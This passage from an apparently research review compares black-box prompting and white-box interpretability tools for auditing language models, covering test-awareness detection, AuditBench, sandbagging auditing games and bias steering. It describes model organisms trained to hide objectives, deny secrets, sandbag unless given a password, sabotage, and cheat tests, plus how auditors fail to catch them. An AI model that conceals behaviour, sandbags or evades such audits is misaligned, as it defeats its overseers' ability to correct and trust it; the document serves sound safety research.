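The method also requires a lot of compute. The second stage of training for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer then generates hundreds of tokens to explain each activation, so explaining every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic has released its code and autoencoders for several open models, but an API customer cannot apply them to a closed model because the verbalizer needs the model's activations.

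### Awareness and its effect on the answer

Someone judging a test most needs to know whether awareness changed the result, and an explanation may not contain that information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood examined a related problem with two of the smaller released autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Sood asked each model questions with and without some pressure towards one answer, such as a user's stated opinion, and counted the model as swayed if its answer moved towards the pressure. Sood then used a simple classifier to try to recover three facts from the words of the explanations.

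On survey questions about people's opinions, the classifier identified the model's answer almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.98). It could usually identify the direction of the pressure (0.81 and 0.92 in the cases with enough data), but it did little better than chance at telling whether the pressure had changed the answer (0.58 to 0.60). It did much better on a second dataset (0.83 to 0.92), but that dataset contains only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have helped the classifier.

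The activations contained more information than the explanations. In one comparison, a linear probe using a single dimension scored 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the explanations. Sood also added a sentence to each explanation stating whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training may not reward the verbalizer for reporting this fact. The same could apply to the effect of test awareness. An autoencoder that leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained can omit a small but important part of an activation with little increase in reconstruction error.

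Sood compared the model's outputs with and without the pressure to find out which answers it had changed. An API customer can make the same kind of comparison for test awareness by running a more realistic and a less realistic version of a scenario. But rewriting a scenario may also change other things that affect the reply.

### Asking the model afterwards

An API customer can also ask the model, after it has replied, whether the conversation looked like a test. This costs almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues object that the question mentions testing and so may create the suspicion it is meant to measure. Asking after the reply at least keeps the question from affecting the original behaviour, and the customer can ask the same question after real conversations to see how often the model says yes without good reason.

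Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that such answers might track a model's belief, but they give two reasons to prefer an autoencoder. A model that is asked can reread the whole conversation and notice clues it missed while replying. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so they expect it to have less opportunity to make new inferences. They add that a deceptive model might lie about what it had recognized, whereas the verbalizer's training rewards a full description of the activation.

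The second reason is stronger, because auditors most need to catch models that lie about recognizing tests. The first is speculative, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The verbalizer is a capable language model, and it could infer a test from an activation that represents only a contrived plot. Researchers could settle some of this by asking the follow-up question on the transcripts from the validation experiments and checking whether the answers also change with the realism of the prompts. This would not show whether a deceptive model would answer truthfully, which researchers can only establish with models whose secrets they already know.

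## Finding hidden behaviours with and without access to internals

To test whether a method can uncover a model's hidden behaviour, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. They train an ordinary model to have one and call the result a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists breed for experiments. They then give different tools to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often each tool leads to the right answer. The auditors in one early contest were people, but most are now language models, because people can't repeat the test once they have learned the answer.

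In these contests, good prompting has usually done better than tools that read activations. But the best prompting tools require more control over the input than an ordinary chat API allows.

### A model that plays to its grader

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believes reward models score highly. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's replies during training, so that the language model learns to write replies that score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a model of this kind, describe two stages of training. The model first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further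 training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, auditors had to find the motive behind all the odd behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data found the motive, and the one with only API access did not. We can't tell from this result whether the weights or the data mattered, because a team could have come across the invented paper just by searching the training data.

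Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that attempted the same contest with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to stick with its first hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic also used this contest while developing the agent.

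Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. But the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when it had been trained on text that included the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the successful autoencoder was little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating data. If so, the insiders' advantage came largely from what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, and activations contributed less than they first appeared to.

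### Three small secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of tools more directly, with no training data to search. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. A small language model, acting as auditor, then had to guess the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool. The table shows which tools performed best when the exchange was a direct attempt to extract the secret.

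| Secret | What the model does with it | Most successful tools |
|---|---|---|
| A single word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") | Gives hints about the word but never writes it | None worked well alone |
| An instruction encoded in the prompt | Follows the instruction but won't decode it | Prefilling and user persona sampling, both above 90% |
| The user's gender | Gives advice suited to that gender but denies knowing it | Prefilling and user persona sampling, both above 90% |

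Both winning tools write part of the conversation for the model, for example by starting its reply with "My secret is:" (prefilling). They did poorly when the secret was a single word, because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language noticeably raised the success rate.

White-box tools also helped with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but less. Cywiński and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model can decline a direct question about its secret without using the secret, so there may be nothing in the activations to find. Prefilling avoids this because the model has to produce an answer.

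The white-box tools did better on ordinary requests, such as a health question where the right advice depends on the user's gender. On these requests, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. To check that the information came from the secret, the team took the same readings from the original models, before the secret training. Those readings did not help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The trained models' activations therefore did contain the secrets. However, the team did not try prefilling on the ordinary requests, so this part of the experiment does not show which kind of tool is better.

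The test was also artificially short. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a human questioner might have worked out any of these secrets in a long conversation, which would have made both kinds of tool unnecessary.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger contest and let the auditor hold whole conversations. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally.

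They taught some models each behaviour through demonstrations, which were chat transcripts of the assistant showing the behaviour. Other models learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to, using one of two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on transcripts with the confession removed. The second, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalized the original confessions and produced models that confessed less. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two teaching methods and the two ways of suppressing confession gave 56 models.

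The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The auditor could always chat with the model, and most of the tools below supplemented chat.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate | Available through an ordinary chat API? |
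|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | yes |
| Transcripts of Petri audits | 30.9% | yes |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or raw text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% | prefilling on some models; the others no |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% | on some models |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% | no |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% | no |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | no |

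The auditor gained from the tools only when it had a helper model, which wrote a varied set of inputs for a tool, ran the target on all of them and returned every input with its output.

The three best tools don't use the model's internals, so in that sense black-box methods won. But customers of an ordinary chat API can rarely use these tools, so the relevant figure for them is 35.5%. A company could let auditors write the raw text that the model receives, which would close much of the gap without revealing any activations.

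The averages hide large differences between the kinds of models. On models that had learned from documents, raw text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time after supervised fine-tuning against confession, and 82.6% after KTO. This makes sense because these models learned about their behaviour by predicting documents, and raw text completion has them write more documents. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the gains were modest after fine-tuning and largely disappeared after KTO. For the demonstration-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

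White-box tools helped with only one group of models, those that had learned from documents and received supervised fine-tuning against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the corresponding models taught by demonstration, both rates were about 34%. After KTO, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 points on models taught by documents and by 3.8 points on those taught by demonstration.

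One tool, honesty steering, pulls these averages down. In the group where white-box tools helped, the auditor did 11 points worse with it than with chat alone. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 51% in that group, which is a respectable improvement but still far below 86.6%.

Results varied even more between individual behaviours. One set of models argues against AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. On one of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two helper-assisted prompting tools. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. User persona sampling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one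 version of this model and 14 on another, because the model, when writing the user's turn, generated users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

With only 14 behaviours, a different list could easily change the order of tools with similar scores. The best prompting tools beat chat by too much for the choice of behaviours to explain, but their lead depends heavily on the models that learned their behaviours from documents.

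A tool that works on the weights may do better where the others failed. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) trains a small set of additional weights that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes it describe what fine-tuning taught it. The training uses 520 models with known behaviours, plus blends of those models for variety. In tests on versions of the AuditBench models built from Qwen3 14B, using blends raised the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%.

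The largest gain was 7.3 points, on models taught by demonstration and trained with KTO, where Sheshadri and colleagues' tools added almost nothing. The gain was only 0.36 points on models taught by documents and trained with KTO, where raw text completion had done so well. The two approaches may therefore complement each other, but their success rates aren't comparable because Boëlle and colleagues count single answers, while Sheshadri and colleagues count investigations that end in ten guesses.

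### Evidence that doesn't lead to an answer

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful information about the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the auditor. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and find three causes.

The auditor sometimes failed to use a good tool or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs where it had raw text completion without a helper, it never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway, which did not push the model towards revealing anything.

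Other tools misled the auditor. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the auditor spent its time investigating the false confessions. Petri's transcripts caused a milder version of the same problem. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as auditors without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Auditors with summaries found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

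An auditor could notice good evidence and still fail to work out what it meant. One group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder surfaced a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The same problem occurred with black-box tools. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the auditor mistook this for sycophancy.

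The gap makes it harder to compare black-box and white-box tools. The success rate with prompting tools rose from about 35% to between 52% and 58% when a helper model operated them. The team filtered noise from the white-box tools' output but did not give them a helper that chose varied inputs. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of legislation, most of those activations may contain no trace of it, much as the secrets in the previous contest were sometimes absent during a refusal. A helper that searched for revealing prompts and then read the activations might narrow the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may need less help.

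So AuditBench gives good evidence about what automated auditors in 2025 could do with each tool, but weaker evidence about how much information activations contain.

### An audit with natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they describe activations in words that an auditor can use directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden motive from Marks and colleagues' contest. They trained the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that did not include the documents about the invented Oxford paper. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the original contest.

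Without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the model's motive 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the autoencoder's explanations of the model's activations, which described the behaviour as an instance of known reward model biases.

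The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably raise the success rate in any version of the test. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model bias, so it could identify that behaviour but not the reason for it. The natural language autoencoder helped auditors explain the odd behaviours but did not significantly increase the number they found.

The verbalizer, the part that writes the explanations, started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford paper. It could have recognized chocolate in an activation and supplied the rest from memory. However, the successful autoencoder read activations from just before the middle of the model, while others, trained on activations from two thirds of the way through, mentioned specific biases but never the general idea of reward model bias. If the verbalizer's memory were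 the full explanation, the choice of layer should have mattered less. An auditor also may not care where the information came from, as long as it is true and the method works without the training data.

The scoring may also have helped auditors with the new tool a little. The team added a clause to an existing grader to credit reports that established the motive from the model's internals. That seems fair, since the old grader undervalued such evidence, but it gave these auditors another way to earn credit.

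Unexpectedly, auditors who could search only the first-stage training text, which included the invented documents, did better than those who could search all the training data. They often found the documents almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no further advantage. Auditors with all the data tended to assume that the fault lay in the later stages and searched there. The natural language autoencoder raised their success rate.

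A 13% success rate is low for a single audit, but an investigator can run many. If the runs are independent, ten of them have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, which somebody would then have to recognize among about nine wrong ones. The experiment also doesn't show how the method compares with the best prompting tools in AuditBench. The audited model had learned about the biases from documents, so raw text completion with a helper might have worked well on it.

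### When some of the models are innocent

In the contests so far, every model had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor knew it. A real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find, and false alarms have consequences. In AuditBench, an auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than one is able to, without raising false alarms. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team also gave models harmless oddities, such as double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to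 decide which models were sandbagging.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three non-sandbagging models as sandbaggers. The sandbagger they missed had been trained to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked genuine. Taylor and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the team's reliance on transcripts and prompting. A deception probe correctly identified one sandbagger across many tests, but it also raised false alarms on models with the planted oddities, and the team couldn't tell when to trust it. This is the clearest case of a white-box tool outperforming black-box tools on the same models, although the blue team still lost the contest.

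In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. An outsider could do this only if the provider offers fine-tuning.

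Models without planted loyalties can also appear to have them. Lamerton and Roger trained models to secretly favour one politician, then gave Petri's auditor full details of the politician and the conditions under which the loyalty should appear. Of 20 audits of their smallest model, 40% drew out replies that looked loyal, compared with 70% of the audits of the same model before they trained it.

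Their fixed tests included prefilling, raw text completion and user persona sampling, the three tools that did best in AuditBench. Knowing the conditions but not the politician still led to no detections, and knowing the politician raised the best result to only 17%. The team used ten hand-written prompts for each technique, so a helper that generated more varied prompts might have done better. They tried no white-box tools, so their result is evidence that prompting has limits, but not that white-box tools would do better. A language model that read samples of the training data did succeed in picking out planted examples.

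Audits have done better against models that make no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. The person did not accuse either of two innocent models.

### How far planted behaviours resemble natural ones

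All of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models. If that training leaves traces that a naturally arising behaviour would not, a tool may do well in a contest by detecting those traces.

In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep a secret word or to know the user's gender, using small datasets that covered nothing else. The models' activations were then biased towards the secret even when it was irrelevant, and white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the word. After the team retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat mixed in, no tool worked well on the secret word.

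Training can also harm a model in ways that make white-box tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should compare a model organism with the model they started from. The organism should show the planted behaviour only in the intended circumstances, keep the original's knowledge and conversational ability, and write reasoning that is hard to tell apart from the original's. Its activations on ordinary text should not reveal the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that most earlier work had checked only a few of these points.

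Among 19 existing small models trained to have harmless quirks, the logit lens better revealed the quirks of models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). General ability and logit lens performance were similarly linked on Pando, a benchmark of hidden decision rules. A poor logit lens result may therefore reflect damage to the model as much as a weakness in the tool. The opposite problem also occurred among the 19 models, as the activations of some that had learned from documents gave hints of the quirk even on unrelated text.

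That second finding is relevant to AuditBench, where white-box tools helped only on models taught by documents. Traces of the training may have made those models easier to read. But the best prompting tools also made most of their gains on such models, so the traces don't clearly favour white-box tools over prompting tools, or the reverse.

Wang and colleagues then trained their own models with three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively and prescribing low doses to Asian patients. They made 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B and had an agent audit each one. Adding any of three white-box tools to questioning helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Questioning alone tended to work better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a rank correlation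 of 0.79).

Wang and colleagues found no simple rule for correcting the results of a damaged model. Among models with the racial bias, better medical knowledge correlated with activations that revealed more about the bias. Among models with the gender bias, better conversational ability correlated with activations that revealed less. The researchers do not claim that the damage itself caused these differences.

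Their most practical suggestion is to move a trained model part of the way back towards the original. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after training, the new weights are

(1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where q is between 0 and 1. In one model with the age bias, a q of 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while the model's other abilities moved back towards the original's. Wang and colleagues also advise against mixing in unrelated chat without a specific reason, because it changed the style of the model's reasoning. This looks like a contradiction of what Cywiński and colleagues did, but the medical models had almost no traces in their activations to begin with, so there was nothing for the chat to fix.

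A model organism could pass all these checks and still be unlike a model that went wrong by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas behaviours that arise naturally may be more spread out and harder to find. Natural behaviours could also be easier to find, because a model that starts sandbagging without being trained to might write out its plan. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so those models could sandbag without reasoning about it in writing.

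It is also unclear which of AuditBench's training methods better resembles how hidden behaviours arise naturally. When a developer accidentally rewards bad behaviour, the model learns from its own actions, which seems closer to training on demonstrations than to training on documents that describe the behaviour. If so, the results for models trained on demonstrations matter most, and in those neither prompting nor white-box tools added much to ordinary chat.

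Black-box and white-box methods have both found problems that nobody planted. An Anthropic agent that only holds conversations noticed that Claude 4 models tended to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Natural language autoencoders, which use a model's internals, helped trace Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. The conversational agent also found seven of ten planted behaviours in Anthropic's tests. The success rate for unplanted problems is unknown, because nobody knows how many the audits missed.

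## Predicting decisions and measuring bias with and without access to internals

A white-box tool can look useful merely because researchers compared it with poor questioning. In AuditBench, for example, the white-box tools would have looked better against the prompting tools if the prompting tools had not had a helper model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a test that controls for it, in which the auditor has to predict a model's decisions on new cases.

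### A limit on what internals can add

Suppose an investigator wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. They already have a transcript D of earlier questions and answers, and the model's own explanation V of its decisions. A white-box tool then supplies an additional output W, such as a list of active features. Zhong and colleagues prove that

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

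The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half that information. If the model's explanation already reveals its rule, W adds no information, and no white-box tool can improve on the best prediction made from D, V and X.

The bound is loose above zero. The outcome of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats of information, the unit used in the formula. Under the bound, a tool that supplied only 0.02 nats could still raise accuracy by 10 percentage points. The bound also compares the best possible predictors. A real investigator may overlook a pattern in the transcript, so a tool that points it out can help without adding any information.

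### 720 models with known rules

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow randomly generated rules. Each input gives ten facts about a car, a film or a request to an AI system, and the model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user should buy the car. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. A simple rule might be to buy any used car that costs less than $20,000.

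The team trained 240 models on the answers alone and 240 to add the true reason after each answer. It trained the remaining 240 to add a false reason, taken from a second rule that used entirely different facts.

To test a tool, the team showed GPT-5.1 ten random inputs, the model's answers and the tool's output for those inputs, and asked it to work out the rule behind the answers. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 more inputs. The prompting tool, prefilling, began the model's response with its answer and the word "because". Two of the white-box tools used gradients to estimate how strongly each fact affected the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". One used ordinary gradients, and the other, relevance patching, used a modified backward pass.

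The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's decisions. The margins of error are about two points either way.

| What the auditor had besides the ten examples | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation, from prefilling | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
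| Ordinary gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing (a map of how features affect each other and the answer) | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| A vote among decision trees, with no language model | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

When the models' self-explanations were truthful, prompting did best, although its lead over relevance patching was within the margin of error. When the self-explanations were false, prompting did slightly worse than the examples alone, and relevance patching did better than both. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any group.

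The last row shows the results of a program that generated 200,000 decision trees, discarded those that conflicted with the ten examples, and predicted by a vote among the rest. The program used no internals or explanations, but it did assume that the rule was a decision tree, which GPT-5.1's instructions did not mention. On average, it closed about 60% of the gap between the examples alone and relevance patching. Some of the benefit of relevance patching may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 make better use of the examples, which would weaken the case for gradients.

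Relevance patching was clearly better at identifying which facts the rule used. For models without explanations, its F1 score on this was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the voting program and 0.62 for the examples alone. Accuracy rose less because GPT-5.1 also had to work out the thresholds, such as the price above which the model would refuse to buy.

### Why gradients helped

A model that reads about a BMW will probably represent the brand whether or not the brand affects its decision. Most of the tools mainly detected what a model represented, not what affected its decision. For one model, whose rule was to buy any used car, the sparse autoencoder features included ones for BMWs, car models and vehicle safety, and GPT-5.1 had no way to identify which ones affected the decision. Relevance patching scored the car's condition highest of the ten facts.

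Zhong and colleagues checked this in 80 models by analysing what made each tool's scores vary from fact to fact. After they accounted for which fact was being scored and the fact's value, whether the fact was in the rule explained a further 56% of the variation for relevance patching and 19% for ordinary gradients, but only 2% for the logit lens. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored.

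This difference follows from what the tools measure. A fact that doesn't affect the answer should have a small gradient, even if the activations represent it clearly. But gradients require more access than recorded activations do.

### A small model and ten fixed queries

Gemma 2 2B is a very small model by current standards, and real decisions rarely depend on a few neatly labelled facts. Even in this simple setting, no tool did much better than guessing on rules that used four facts. Accuracy was between 57% and 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. An AI agent spent 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the method and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

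The fixed queries matter more for the comparison with API access. The auditor could not choose the ten inputs, whereas a real investigator would change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changed. Zhong and colleagues did this, with 10,000 changes per fact, to establish which facts each model actually used. Gradients estimated the same thing from a handful of inputs. Relevance patching beat the examples alone by about ten points with three examples and about four with ten, and its lead kept shrinking as more were added. Gradients are therefore most useful when queries are scarce. An API customer who can send enough well-chosen queries should be able to find the same facts without gradients.

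### Explanations from ordinary models

The models in *Pando* were truthful or untruthful because researchers had trained them to be. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how informative explanations are in 18 ordinary models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other language models then predicted its decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

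(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, it removes a fifth of the errors and scores 0.2. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanation raised accuracy more than an explanation from a different model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger.

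Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Only the sexes had changed, so the stated principle cannot have been the whole reason for its first choice.

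### Biases that models do not mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such cases using only prompts. A language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might influence the decision. For each attribute, it writes two versions of every application, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes it. The method then considers only the applications where the decision differed between versions. It reports an unmentioned bias if the differences go one way significantly more often than the other, after correcting for the number of attributes tested, and the model being tested cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of these applications.

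Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In a hiring task with seven models, the unmentioned gender and race biases favoured women and Black candidates, typically by three to five points. The search for biases also found that one model preferred Spanish speakers, a bias that earlier hand-designed tests had not covered.

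The result of a prompt-based test can depend heavily on how realistic the prompts are. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once hiring prompts included details such as the company's culture and a limit on how many candidates to accept. Differences in interview rates of up to 12% then appeared in both commercial and open models. Editing the race and gender directions in the activations, which requires internal access, brought the differences below 2.5%.

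### Auditing bias by steering

An auditor who has the weights can change how the model represents a protected attribute instead of rewriting the prompt. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) did this for gender and race in four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis.

For gender, they computed a vector from sentences containing gendered language, giving more weight to sentences that the model itself associated strongly with one gender. They removed explicit mentions of gender from the test prompts, then replaced each activation x with

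x − ((x − m)·u)u + λv,

where u is the gender direction with length one, v is the same direction rescaled, and m is the average activation for neutral texts. The subtraction puts every activation at the same neutral point along the gender direction, which plain ablation does not guarantee. The last term then moves the activation towards "male" when λ is negative and towards "female" when it is positive.

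They varied λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, recorded the decisions, and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the sensitivity score. If the predicted rate of bad credit is 45% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the slope is −5 points, meaning the model treats women more favourably.

For comparison, Cyberey and colleagues ran the usual black-box test, which in credit scoring meant stating the applicant's gender in the prompt and comparing average results for women and men. Llama 3.1 8B showed a difference of only 0.7 points, but its sensitivity score was −5.1. Most models showed little bias on admissions and medical diagnosis under both methods, so steering does not produce large effects on every task.

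To check that the bias in credit scoring was real, the team replaced the stated gender in the prompts with first names, using US birth records to find how often parents gave each name to girls. Names given more often to girls scored higher along the models' gender directions, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. The table compares the three measurements. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as bad risks less often.

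| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Steering | Most strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 or −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B, a finance model | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

(Cyberey and colleagues give two different figures for Qwen in the first column.)

Prompts that indicated gender through names showed bias in the same direction as steering in all four models, including the finance model, where stating the gender had shown the opposite. This is good evidence that steering had detected something that affects decisions on ordinary prompts. It is also a clear case of the elicitation confounder, because a better prompt revealed most of what the first one had missed. An API customer could have started with names, as Arcuschin and colleagues' method sometimes does.

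The sizes are harder to compare. The slope is the change per unit of λ, and the range from "male" to "female" is two units, so a slope of −5.1 implies a total change of about 10 points. How far a unit moves the activation depends on how the team scaled the vector, and they acknowledge that their scaling may not suit real audit data. The size of the name effect also depended on which names they used. Llama's difference was 4.3 points for the most extreme names but fell to 1.3 when the team included all names that were at least 90% male or female. A name that is 95% female is still a strong signal of gender, so something else about the most extreme names, such as their ethnic associations, may have contributed to the larger difference.

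The largest result in the study has weaker support. In the trial task, the only evidence is a statement by the defendant, written in either African American or standard English. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often, but its sensitivity score for race was 19.7. With a vector computed from a different dataset, that score fell to 4.6. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the layer and scale of the two vectors. When they stated the defendant's race in the prompt, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. They ran the name check only on credit scoring, so it cannot show which of these numbers best predicts how the model would treat real defendants.

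Steering had the clear advantage of disturbing the rest of the decision less. The team measured how much of the variation in credit decisions came from each of the other main factors, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names. The model can infer more than gender from a name, and an auditor using prompts cannot easily separate the effect of gender from the effect of that other information.

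### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

*Pando* tested tools on rules that researchers had trained into models, whereas *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on behaviour that arose by itself. An investigating agent read 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users, and picked out unexpected behaviour. It then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, sampled 30 new replies to each version, and recorded which edits changed the behaviour.

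In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B about a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names apparently misled it, since it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

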